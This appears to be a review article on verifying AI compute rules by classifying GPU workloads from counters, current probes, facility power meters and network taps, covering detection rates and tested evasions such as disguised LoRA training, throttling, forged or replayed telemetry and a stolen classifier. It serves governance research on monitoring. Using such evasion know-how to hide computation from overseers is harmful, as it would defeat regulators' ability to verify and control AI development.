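# Telling harmful from benign AI actions by compute, power and network signatures

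## What a monitor can measure and how it is judged

Workload classification means working out what a computer is doing from measurements of its hardware, without reading the programs, data or messages on it. A workload is the computation a processor is running, such as training a model, answering requests or mining cryptocurrency. Developers train and run most AI models on chips called GPUs. A busy GPU draws current, heats up, fills its memory and exchanges data with other chips, in patterns that vary with the workload. Cloud companies already record much of this to bill customers and maintain their machines. Researchers in AI governance ask whether the same measurements could reveal that somebody is secretly training a large model or using a finished one to cause harm.

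Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing its weights.

### Who wants such monitoring

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for governments to check that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and an inspector would check that the saved weights matched it. This method does not rely on power or utilisation. It would provide strong evidence, but it depends on security features that many of the chips already sold do not have.

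In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies do the monitoring. These companies know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and they often log power use, network traffic and how hard each chip is working. Heim and colleagues judged that such records would probably be enough to recognise large-scale training and inference, and to estimate how much computation a customer had used. They considered it currently impossible to find out which data went into a model, or what code a customer ran, without looking at the data or code directly. Their test case was US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and was in force from October 2023 until it was rescinded in January 2025.

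States that want to limit AI by treaty have a harder version of the problem, because they would be checking on rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, taps on the links between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Power meters have the modest role of helping an inspector estimate how much computing a site has done and check whether the declared work adds up to that total. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get round the technical layers until research on them has progressed substantially.

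*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists workload classification from external measurements among its tools, and warns that monitoring by software may be easier to subvert. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime that forbids training above a threshold but does not restrict inference on existing models. If somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inference would need monitoring too. Monitors would then have to recognise prohibited work, such as the development of biological weapons, or confirm that chips run only approved models. Barnett thinks containment at that stage could be prohibitively difficult.

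*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) asks whether the data that cloud companies already collect could be used to classify workloads reliably, for example to decide whether a training run exceeds a compute threshold or "whether an inference workload involves malicious cyberactivity". It adds that any method would have to keep working as hardware, software and algorithms change, and against customers who add noise or split their work across several accounts or providers.

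### Kind of computation, task and harm

Those two examples appear in the same sentence but require very different information. Whether a training run exceeds a threshold depends on the kind and amount of computation. Whether inference involves malicious cyber activity depends on what task the computation serves and whether that task is harmful. Identifying the kind of computation does not reveal the task, and even knowing the task may not be enough to determine whether it is harmful.

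An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can issue commands and read the results. Suppose someone tells an agent to scan a company's network to find out which machines respond and which services they offer. The GPU running the model processes each batch of results and produces the next command, which is inference. A power measurement might show that the GPU is running inference, but it would show the same if the agent were booking flights.

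The scan runs on the computer that executes the agent's commands, which may be in a different building from the GPU. It typically appears on that computer's network link as connection attempts to many addresses in quick succession, and a monitor might well identify the task from this pattern. But a company's security staff also scan their own network to find weak points before an intruder does, and their traffic can look exactly the same as an intruder's. The two scans differ in whether the network's owner agreed to them, which doesn't affect current draw or packet sizes.

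Shavit makes the same observation about training. A model trained for social benefit and a model trained for criminal misuse need the same hardware, and the two runs differ at most in their code and data.

### What a GPU does in training and in inference

Different kinds of computation have different physical effects. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of tokens and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the GPU works back through the model's layers and calculates how each weight contributed to the errors. In the weight update, a procedure called the optimizer adjusts the weights accordingly. These steps then repeat with the next batch. Inference uses only forward passes.

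*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) bases much of its case on the arithmetic of forward and backward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. If the forward pass on some quantity of text takes *F* operations, training on it takes *F* + 2*F* = 3*F*, against *F* for inference. An operator (whoever owns or runs the hardware) can spread the extra work over time but cannot train the model without it. This constraint is a weaker clue than it may appear, because a power meter measures watts and cannot count tokens. A server that processes three times as much text in inference does roughly the same amount of arithmetic as the training run.

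The weight update is more distinctive. It involves little calculation, but in ordinary training it has to read and rewrite every weight, so memory speed limits it and the chip's arithmetic units are partly idle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current of a single GPU and found that the update causes a brief, deep dip in power. They think the update is the part of training that most makes training stand out.

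Power use in large training runs also rises and falls in a repeating cycle. Thousands of GPUs each process a share of the batch, then must combine their results before any of them can continue. Power is high during the calculation and drops during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the rate at about one cycle per second. Its simulation uses training figures from earlier work on electricity grid stability and varies the rate between runs from 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second. Power stays high for 55 to 80% of each cycle, then falls by about 30% of its peak. The rate also drifts within a run because every step waits for the slowest GPU, and overheating or a congested link can slow a GPU for seconds or hours.

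Inference has two phases. When a request arrives, the GPU first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), in a short burst of heavy calculation that draws a lot of power. It then generates the answer token by token (decode), fetching the model's weights from memory again at each step. Memory access rather than calculation limits the speed of decode, so power is lower. A server handles many requests together and adds or drops some at every step, so its power draw fluctuates a good deal without a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues had no published model of this to use, so they wrote their own. Its structure follows how real serving systems schedule work, but they chose the sizes of the fluctuations themselves.

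Training a model and serving it to the public also differ in memory and network use. Training needs memory for gradients and optimizer state in addition to the weights. The GPUs in a large training run regularly exchange large blocks of data, but Heim and colleagues expect such a run to communicate little with the outside world. A server that answers the public receives requests and sends replies all day.

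These contrasts reflect how AI is built today, and Barnett notes that future developments might blur the line between training and inference. Some of this blurring already happens routinely in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. Between updates to the weights, the GPUs generate these attempts, which is the same computation as inference.

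### Where a monitor can sit

A signature is a measurable pattern that can be used to recognise a kind of workload. Whether a monitor can detect it depends on where the monitor is. The closest position is inside the chip. NVIDIA GPUs continuously measure themselves and report the results, called telemetry, through software called the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Monitors in other positions rely on side channels, which are physical or timing by-products of computation, such as current draw or the sizes of network packets.

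| Position | What it records | How often | Who could falsify the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVML counters in the GPU | Utilisation of the chip and its memory, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, data sent to and from the rest of the computer | Once a second in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments | Whoever controls the machine's system software |
| Probe on one GPU's power cable | Rapid changes in current | 10 million times a second in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments | Someone with physical access to the probe |
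| Meter for a whole facility | Total power of everything behind it | 20 times a second in Kimpson and colleagues' main simulation | Someone with physical access to the meter |
| Tap on a network link | Size, timing and direction of traffic, and its content if unencrypted | Each packet as it passes | Whoever controls the tap or the equipment that keeps its log |

The last column depends on who monitors whom. If a cloud company monitors a customer, the customer normally controls only its own programs, so the company can trust the counters on its own machines. If a government monitors the company, the company controls all the software and could forge the counter readings or replay old ones from innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume special hardware that makes the readings trustworthy. Gargiulo and Kulp prefer an external probe that belongs to the verifier, the outside party checking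 what the hardware is doing. They concede that this would require access to the building and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

An operator can cheat even if the sensor is tamper-proof. One way is to change the workload, for instance by slowing it down or mixing it with something else, so that accurate readings mislead the verifier. Both this and falsifying the readings are called evasion. An operator can also corrupt the reference that the verifier compares the readings with. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the verifier owns the probe and holds earlier recordings of permitted work as a reference. One of the paper's tests covers an operator who trains a model while the verifier is recording the supposedly permitted workload.

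A monitor's sampling speed and position also affect which parts of a signature it can measure. One reading a second is too slow to trace a cycle that lasts about a second, so a detector that uses NVML counters at that rate has to rely mainly on averages and slower trends. The probe has the opposite limitation, since Gargiulo and Kulp's model passes only changes faster than about 34 per second and so captures rapid variation in the current but not its steady level. A facility meter adds up the power used by every machine behind it, and the power supplies in between can smooth the signal. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the meter can still follow the training cycle if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. By their own account, it detects a periodic schedule, so other machinery with a similar period would also trigger it.

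What a network monitor can measure depends mainly on which link it taps. Taps between the chips of a cluster, as Baker and colleagues propose, would capture the exchanges that a training run depends on. A tap on the connection to the outside world misses those exchanges but records the agent's scan.

### How to judge a detector

A detector is a program that takes such measurements and flags the cases it considers to be targets. In most of this research it is a statistical classifier, which learns from examples with known answers. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 periods of GPU use, of which 100 are really training, and produces these (invented) results:

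| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really training | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Anything else | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 122 | 878 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector flags 95 of 100 target cases and 27 of 900 harmless ones. Its detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of target cases it flags, or 95%. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, or 3%. (For a detector of training, "harmless" means only "not training".) Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are targets, which is 95 of 122, or about 78%. More than a fifth of the alarms are false, even though the detector flags only 3% of harmless cases. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of monitored cases that are targets, and it falls as targets become rarer.

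Papers often report accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector labels correctly. In the table it is 968 of 1,000, or 96.8%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

On undisguised workloads, Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.9%, a false-positive rate of 3.06% and a precision of 97.4%. The precision is far higher than in the invented example, at almost the same false-positive rate, because 867 of the 1,404 runs in their whole collection were training. A data centre that mostly serves customers would have a very different mix.

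A detector's error rates also depend partly on who sets its threshold. Most detectors produce a score, and someone decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms in order to miss less, while a cloud company would rather avoid falsely accusing its customers. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of a mistaken report to a regulator.

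All these figures depend on which cases the researchers tested. A detector can do well by memorising the quirks of particular models or machines, so a fair trial also tests it on a model, device or evasion strategy that was absent from its training examples. In Rahman and Tajdari's first round of evasion, which manipulated how busy the GPU appeared, the improved detector caught every case once it had learned from examples of the same strategies. When they left one strategy out of the training examples and tested on it, the detection rate ranged from 59% to 100%, depending on the strategy.

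## Training detected from a GPU's own counters

In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari published a test of whether nine counters that NVIDIA GPUs already provide are enough to tell training from other workloads, even when the training is disguised. Reading the counters once a second does not measurably slow the GPU and reveals nothing about the model or its data.

They ran 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU with 192 GB of memory. The 1,404 runs averaged five GPU-minutes each, about 117 GPU-hours in total, whereas a large training run lasts weeks or months. Of the 867 training runs, 446 were ordinary, from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights, and 421 were disguised. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and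 idle GPUs.

### How the classifier works

Rahman and Tajdari cut each run into overlapping windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculate 166 numbers (features) for each window. Of these, 117 are plain statistics of the nine counters, such as the average, the spread and the extremes. Most of the others describe change over time: whether power or utilisation repeats itself after a few seconds, how fast memory use grows, how much of the window the chip spends idle. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and votes on the result. The forest reached 98.2% accuracy. Logistic regression, which only adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.8% on the same data, so the useful information lies partly in combinations of features.

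In the version meant for real use, one forest decides whether the workload is machine learning, and a second decides whether a machine learning workload is training or inference. Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from the second forest's inputs so that it could not memorise how much memory a particular model uses, and so that an evader could not fool it by imitating the usage levels of a different chip.

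They also show why a detector needs to track how a GPU's counters change over time. Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a GPU performs for each byte it fetches from memory, does not reliably separate training from other workloads. On an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, they tested 286 non-training setups chosen to be hard to classify. For 101 of them (35%), arithmetic intensity fell within the range of training. The prefill phase of inference matched training almost exactly.

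### What the 98.2% covers

The classifier is 98.2% accurate on 30-second windows, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. It is almost as accurate on five-second windows, at 98.15%.

The 98.2% figure covers both honest and disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari introduce these figures as the result for undisguised workloads, but their abstract applies the 98.2% to the whole collection. The abstract must be right, because the calculation used 1,396 runs and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised. The classifier had already learned from examples of the same disguises, so the figure is not the detection rate for new kinds of evasion.

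The test was also fairly easy because different runs of the same program could be split between the learning data and the test data, though windows from a single run never were. When Rahman and Tajdari instead held out whole workloads, using only undisguised ones, average accuracy was 97.6%. This small drop suggests that the classifier did not just memorise programs.

There is more reason to doubt the false-positive rate. The paper says its collection has no data-processing pipelines and no inference servers that handle many users at once. Many data-centre GPUs mainly run such servers. The experiments therefore don't show whether the classifier would flag 3% of that work, or much more or less, and even 3% would mean many false alarms across a large fleet.

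The classifier worked very well on GPU models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200 (99.8% in their table, 99.4% in their text). Oddly, these scores are mostly higher than those from training and testing on a single GPU model, which went as low as 95.1% on the laptop chip. One likely explanation is that the other eight GPUs had run many of the same programs, so the classifier had already seen much of the software it was tested on. Training on varied hardware clearly matters too, since a classifier trained on one consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

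### Five rounds of evasion

Rahman and Tajdari then worked in rounds. In each round, they devised new ways to disguise training, tested them against the existing classifier, and retrained the classifier on the results. They ended up with 20 families of strategies.

After each retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had seen. A real evader would try something new, so the detection rate for a family of disguises left out of the classifier's training data is more informative. The table shows this rate beside the rate for the classifier before the round.

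| Round | General kind of evasion | Detection before the round | Held-out detection after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading the disguise over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
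| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Held-out detection averages 95.2% across the 18 families from rounds one to four, and 92.2% with the two families from round five included. Weighting each family equally is a reasonable way to summarise the experiments, but it doesn't give a good forecast of what a monitor would catch, because an evader will look for the method that works best. The lowest detection rate in the first four rounds is 59%, for a family from round one.

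The two ends of the 43–87% for round five are detection rates for different kinds of training. The classifier detected 87% of the disguised runs that trained a whole model and 43% of those that used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that changes only a small number of weights. LoRA leaves a faint trace to begin with, and the evader diluted it further with other work. Before the classifier was retrained, the best disguise in this round escaped detection 94% of the time.

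Rahman and Tajdari describe round five as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. Under their design, however, the monitoring software runs on the monitored machine, in the evader's building, so a developer might obtain the classifier without infiltrating the regulator. They require protection against replacing the classifier, but a guarantee that the software is genuine does not by itself keep it secret.

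The paper's strongest results are for several GPUs, and they matter most for governance because nobody trains a frontier model on one GPU. The classifier scored at least 99.6% on every held-out family in this group. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between the GPUs in a machine. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could only have detected its indirect effects, for example on power and utilisation. The four multi-GPU families are also closely related to one another and to two single-GPU families from round three, so the classifier had trained on similar families even when one was held out.

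Each of these runs used one machine with at most eight GPUs. The evaders worked within PyTorch, the standard software for building models, and did not write low-level GPU code, which would give them finer control over the chip. The held-out tests contain only training, so they measure missed cases but not false alarms. A classifier could score well on them by labeling workloads as training more readily, whether or not they are.

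### What the energy argument proves

Rahman and Tajdari expect monitors to be able to detect disguised training in the long run, because no disguise can remove the extra energy the backward pass uses. For a language model with *N* weights, the usual estimate is about 2*N* arithmetic operations per token for inference and 6*N* for training.

This constraint is real, but whether it exposes anybody depends on what else the verifier knows. Suppose a company declares that a group of GPUs served 300 billion tokens with a certain model. In fact it served 150 billion and trained the same model on 50 billion:

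- declared work: 2*N* × 300 billion = 600 billion × *N*
- actual work: 2*N* × 150 billion + 6*N* × 50 billion = 600 billion × *N*

The totals are identical, so a verifier who knew only the total would find nothing wrong. A verifier who could also count the tokens sent to customers would find only half as many as expected. The energy argument is strong only when someone can independently check how much honest work took place.

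Even with a reliable token count, the verifier can only estimate how much energy the declared work should use. The same number of operations doesn't use exactly the same energy in each case, because generating text one token at a time involves far more memory traffic per operation than training does. A small enough training run therefore fits within the estimate's margin of error.

The classifier has no such total anyway, because it sees only a 30-second window. Energy over that window is average power multiplied by 30 seconds, and a GPU at full load draws about as much as its power limit allows whether it is training or processing prompts. Rahman and Tajdari point out that Microsoft's cloud data centres used less power for inference than for training. That is consistent with their argument, but it could equally be because a GPU spends much of its time in text generation waiting for memory.

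They also conclude that diluting or slowing a training run would be uneconomic for frontier training, though they give no figures for how much their disguises slowed the training. The cost would depend heavily on who is evading detection. If training gets a tenth of the GPU's time, the project needs ten times as many GPUs or takes ten times as long. That would be ruinous for someone who had to buy the GPUs just for this, but a company that already serves millions of customers can fill the other nine tenths with work its customers pay for.

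### Forged counters

All these detection rates assume that the readings are true, which is doubtful when the inspected company controls the software on its own machines. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with privileged access to the host (the computer containing the GPU) can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log.

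If an operator records a GPU's counters during inference and replays those readings while the GPU is training a model, a classifier cannot detect the training, because the readings it receives are from genuine inference.

Rahman and Tajdari name three guarantees that the hardware would have to provide:

1. The monitor must read the counters by a route that the operator cannot tamper with, for example through a protected part of the GPU's firmware.
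2. The hardware must sign each reading with a built-in secret key, and the signature must cover a fresh random number from the verifier. An old recording would contain the wrong number.
3. The machine must prove that it started the genuine monitoring software (this kind of proof is called attestation). Otherwise the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

These requirements make much of the problem one of hardware security, as the paper acknowledges. According to the follow-up project's description on Manifund, a website where researchers raise money, weaknesses in NVIDIA's software libraries and in any operating system could let an evader insert false readings. The project aims to address this by building a small cluster and monitoring it with physical sensors, including a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors.

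In their paper, Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. On ordinary workloads, each extra watt the GPU reported came with 0.97 extra watts at the wall, so the counter tracked changes in power accurately. The plug readings also showed that the rest of the computer, which the GPU's counters don't measure, drew 68–80 watts with ordinary AI and scientific workloads but 180–230 watts with four of the evasion families, because those disguises kept the main processor busy. An evader who fools the GPU's counters may therefore still be detectable from the rest of the machine's power use, though this experiment used one desktop running one job at a time, and the extra watts would be harder to attribute in a server running many jobs.

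### Measuring a GPU that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues (February 2026) assume that an adversary may control both the host and the GPU. Their verifier sends the GPU puzzles instead of reading its counters, then checks the answers and times the replies. The replies arrive late if the GPU is busy with something else.

They built four kinds of puzzle. One requires a search through many random guesses, which occupies the GPU's parallel processors and its memory. Another consists of steps that the GPU must do one after the other, so extra processors don't help. The third requires multiplying very large matrices, which occupies the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. When a language model was running on the same GPU, replies to these three kinds of puzzle took longer, and a larger model generally slowed them more.

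The fourth puzzle tests memory. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data (60 GB in the experiments on an H100) and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that has to read through it. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection. In the experiments, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to notice. A language model with 72 billion weights did not fit beside the verifier's data and pushed part of it out, so the verifier could detect the model.

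This method is much cruder than reading the counters, because a late reply shows only that the GPU is occupied. The experiments loaded the GPU with inference, not training. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and reported no detection or false-positive rates. Tiny rounding differences in the GPU's arithmetic let them tie an answer to a model of GPU but not to an individual chip, so another GPU of the same model could answer in its place.

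The three puzzles that compete for computing power run continuously, use extra electricity and noticeably slow down legitimate work. The memory test hardly affects speed but takes up most of the memory, so it is a poor fit for a data centre that is supposed to be serving customers. It would suit a rule requiring certain GPUs to stay idle, because the verifier's data both reveals a large model and hinders it.

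### The price of a closer look

If the counters are too coarse, a monitor could use the tools that programmers use to speed up their code. A GPU runs a sequence of small programs called kernels, each doing something like one matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute records details of each kernel's work, including how many operations it performed and how many bytes it loaded. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to check a model without access to its weights.

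Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. The accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave* repository, tests only the model's size. A customer could use it to check that a cloud company is running a model as large as the one it charges for, or a regulator could use it to check that a model is no larger than a permitted maximum. Both checks concern inference, so Wave is not a training detector, and its accuracy is not comparable with the 98.2%.

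Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a job that normally takes one minute would take 13 to 54 minutes. The overhead is this high because Nsight Compute runs each kernel many times to collect all its measurements, as *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026), a study of database queries on GPUs, explains. The same study found that Nsight Systems, a simpler tool that records when each kernel starts and ends, adds very little running time. A training detector based on kernel timings might therefore be practical, although it would reveal more about a customer's program than the nine counters do and would depend just as much on an honest host.

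A monitor could also profile a few seconds of work at random times instead of profiling continuously. Wave's minimum-size check, for example, needs only two generated tokens. Random checks would slow the machine far less on average, but they would miss whatever ran between them.

### How much training

Detecting training, even perfectly, does not show whether the training is forbidden. Students fine-tune small models and hospitals train image classifiers, and no serious proposal would ban this. Rules usually set a threshold for the total number of operations in a training run. The rescinded US order used 10<sup>26</sup>, as does California's law SB 53, and the EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>. A rule may also permit some runs above the threshold and not others, and an approved run produces the same counter readings as an unapproved one of the same kind.

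At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a realistic rate for training on an H100, reaching the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 8,000 GPU-years, or roughly four months on 25,000 GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labels 30 seconds of activity on one GPU. To tell whether a run had crossed the threshold, a monitor would have to recognise training on thousands of chips, work out which of them belonged to the same run, and add up their operations.

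A small experiment on a pair of V100s, data-centre GPUs from 2017, tried out the adding-up. The experimenter ran 88 imitation training jobs of different shapes on random tokens, ten times each, and recorded the power, the memory activity and the traffic between the two GPUs. The estimator works backwards from energy:

operations ≈ (energy used − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per operation

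The experimenter set the constants using two thirds of the jobs, whose true totals were known, and tested the formula on the rest. The median error was 15.1%. Surprisingly, it fell to 12.9% when the formula used power alone, without the data on memory and traffic. Replacing the formula with a small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%.

The experimenter then tried to make the estimates too low, allowing only tricks that at most doubled the GPU-hours. Limiting the GPU's power had no effect, but choosing an unusual shape for the training job did. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimator missed 41% of the operations. At that error, a run of 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would register as 10<sup>26</sup>. A regulator could allow for this by investigating every run estimated above 0.59 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but would then also investigate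 honest developers who stay well below the limit. The neural network had the smallest error on honest jobs but was the easiest to fool.

The monitor also logged one interrupted job as four, a weakness unrelated to the formula. Each of the four would count as smaller than the real job. Adding up all the work on the same GPUs over several months would mostly fix this, if the monitor could separate training from inference.

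The estimator cannot tell training from inference. It assumes that all the work is training and would convert a busy week of inference into an operation count too, so a classifier has to run first, and its errors carry over into the total. The estimator was tested by one person playing both sides, on two GPUs that were busy at least 80% of the time. It took its power readings from the GPU's own sensor, which a dishonest owner could falsify like any other counter. But if power alone is enough for the estimate, the verifier could measure it with its own instrument.

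## Training detected by a current probe on one GPU

A verifier with its own instrument does not have to trust the GPU's counters. Researchers recognised programs from external power measurements before anybody tried this on AI training. In 2021, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues put power meters between an IBM server and its wall sockets, took 200 readings a second and tried to tell which of several standard scientific test programs the server was running (*Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*). They scored the results by macro-F1, which takes the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate for each class and averages it over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. They reached 98% on one version of the programs and 85% on a version that divided the work among processors differently.

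Copos and Peisert wanted to catch people misusing supercomputers, for instance to mine cryptocurrency. Using the power draw of a whole rack, they achieved up to 97% precision and a 95% detection rate. Later researchers reproduced their method with the aim of scheduling jobs around the electricity supply. In *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) plugged a small current sensor into a computer's USB or HDMI port instead of measuring at the power cable. A GPU under heavy load slightly disturbs the power supply it shares with the ports, and this was enough to tell which family of neural network it was running or which video clip it was rendering.

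In these experiments, the classifier chose among programs that were in its training data, and nobody disguised them. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a probe on models that were not in their classifier's training data, and on training runs disguised as inference.

### What the probe senses

The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wound wire in which only a changing current induces a voltage. The researchers clamped it around the power cables of an H200 NVL, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and made five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second.

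The probe therefore cannot measure how much power the GPU uses. It also misses the current that reaches the GPU through its motherboard slot. As a result, its readings cannot be used to estimate the number of operations from energy use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses that problem and derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation of any type is consistent with a power trace.

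A training step in these experiments could last about a second, which is too slow for the probe to follow directly. The step is still visible in the current's rapid fluctuations, which grow and shrink with the GPU's activity. Gargiulo and Kulp calculate the strength of these fluctuations in each 2-millisecond slice. The resulting curve, called the envelope, stays high during the forward and backward passes and dips during the weight update.

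The classifier uses 30 features of each recording. Twenty-two describe the spectrum, or how the fluctuations are distributed across frequencies from 20 Hz to 8 MHz. The other eight describe the envelope, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None of the features depends on the signal's absolute strength. Two random forests then classify the recording in turn, as in Rahman and Tajdari's design.

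### Results on honest work

The recordings cover 17 openly available language models, with ten recordings per model of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the GPU processes several batches before it updates the weights. This gave 170 recordings of inference and 510 of training. Another 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. The model was reloaded before every recording so that traces of the previous run could not help identify the current one.

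The classifier reached 97% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.955 on models absent from its training data. Always answering "training", the most common class, would give 55% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.24.

Most of the 10 million readings a second were unnecessary. Accuracy was still 94.6% with only one reading in 256, a rate slower than an ordinary sound card's. (Accuracy was lower, 92.1%, with one reading in 128, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.) Nearly all the signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of training and inference differ most clearly below 200. A real monitor could therefore use cheaper equipment and store far less data.

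The non-AI workloads were easier to distinguish from training than those a verifier would meet. Most repeated a single operation, such as sorting or multiplying matrices. A scientific simulation that alternates between heavy calculation and memory access might have a rhythm much more like training's, but the collection includes no such workload.

### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four kinds of evasion on all 17 models. They compared a classifier trained only on honest recordings with one also trained on the three kinds of evasion not being tested. The table below gives 95% intervals for the average detection rate across models. The last column gives the loss of training speed compared with honest full fine-tuning, measured on four of the models.

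| General kind of evasion | Detection, honest examples only | Detection, other three kinds added | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshaping the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference, after an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

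Losing 28% of the training speed makes a run take about 1.4 times as long, and losing 69% makes it take 3.3 times as long. That delay would be a serious problem for a frontier training run but tolerable for a fine-tuning job of a few hours. LoRA is normally much faster than full fine-tuning, so the slowdown from the disguise is larger than the table suggests when compared with undisguised LoRA. LoRA is also the least useful of the four for building a new model, because it changes only a small share of the weights, but it would suit somebody adapting an existing model to a forbidden purpose.

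The interval of 48–88% is so wide that the classifier probably caught nearly every disguised LoRA recording of some models and hardly any of others. It missed them because most of its features average over five seconds, while the weight update took up only about 1% of the recording. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. It measures

depth of dip = 1 − (envelope in the quietest 20 milliseconds ÷ median envelope)

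If the median is 100 and the quietest stretch averages 32, the depth is 0.68, which is typical of the disguised LoRA recordings. An idle GPU can also produce a deep dip, so the rule also requires more than half the signal's power during the dip to be below 10,000 cycles a second. This is true of the weight update but not of an idle GPU. When a recording labelled as inference passes both tests, the rule changes the label to training.

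They set the minimum depth using only honest recordings. They chose the lowest value at which the rule would not relabel any honest recording that the forests had correctly kept out of the training class, so the rule causes no new false alarms on those recordings. This value was 0.32 for the classifier that had learned from the other three evasions. To estimate the rule's effect on other recordings, they set the minimum on one part of the honest recordings and tested it on the rest. The rule raised the false-positive rate by 2.5 percentage points for this classifier, by 0.6 points for the one that had learned only from honest work, and by 1.4 points in a test on new models. These estimates come from 170 inference recordings and 250 recordings of the simple non-AI workloads.

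The 98% calls for more caution than the other held-out results because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule specifically to catch this disguise, even though they used no disguised recordings to set the threshold. They did not test the rule against an operator who knew about it and planned around it. They also did not test a new kind of evasion on a new model. Whenever they held out a strategy, the classifier had already been trained on other recordings of the same model, but a real evader might well use both an unfamiliar model and an unfamiliar disguise.

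Gargiulo and Kulp think the probe's faster readings make evasion harder than with NVML counters, which detected 43% of a similar LoRA disguise. This is plausible, since one reading per second cannot show a 20-millisecond dip. But each team built its own disguises, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

### What the recordings leave out

All the recordings come from one GPU, so the classifier could have learned peculiarities of that card's power circuits or of how the probe sat on the cable. If so, its accuracy would fall on a second card, even one of the same type. Gargiulo and Kulp are somewhat encouraged by how well Rahman and Tajdari's classifier transferred between GPU models, but that classifier used slow averages, while Gargiulo and Kulp's depends on finer detail.

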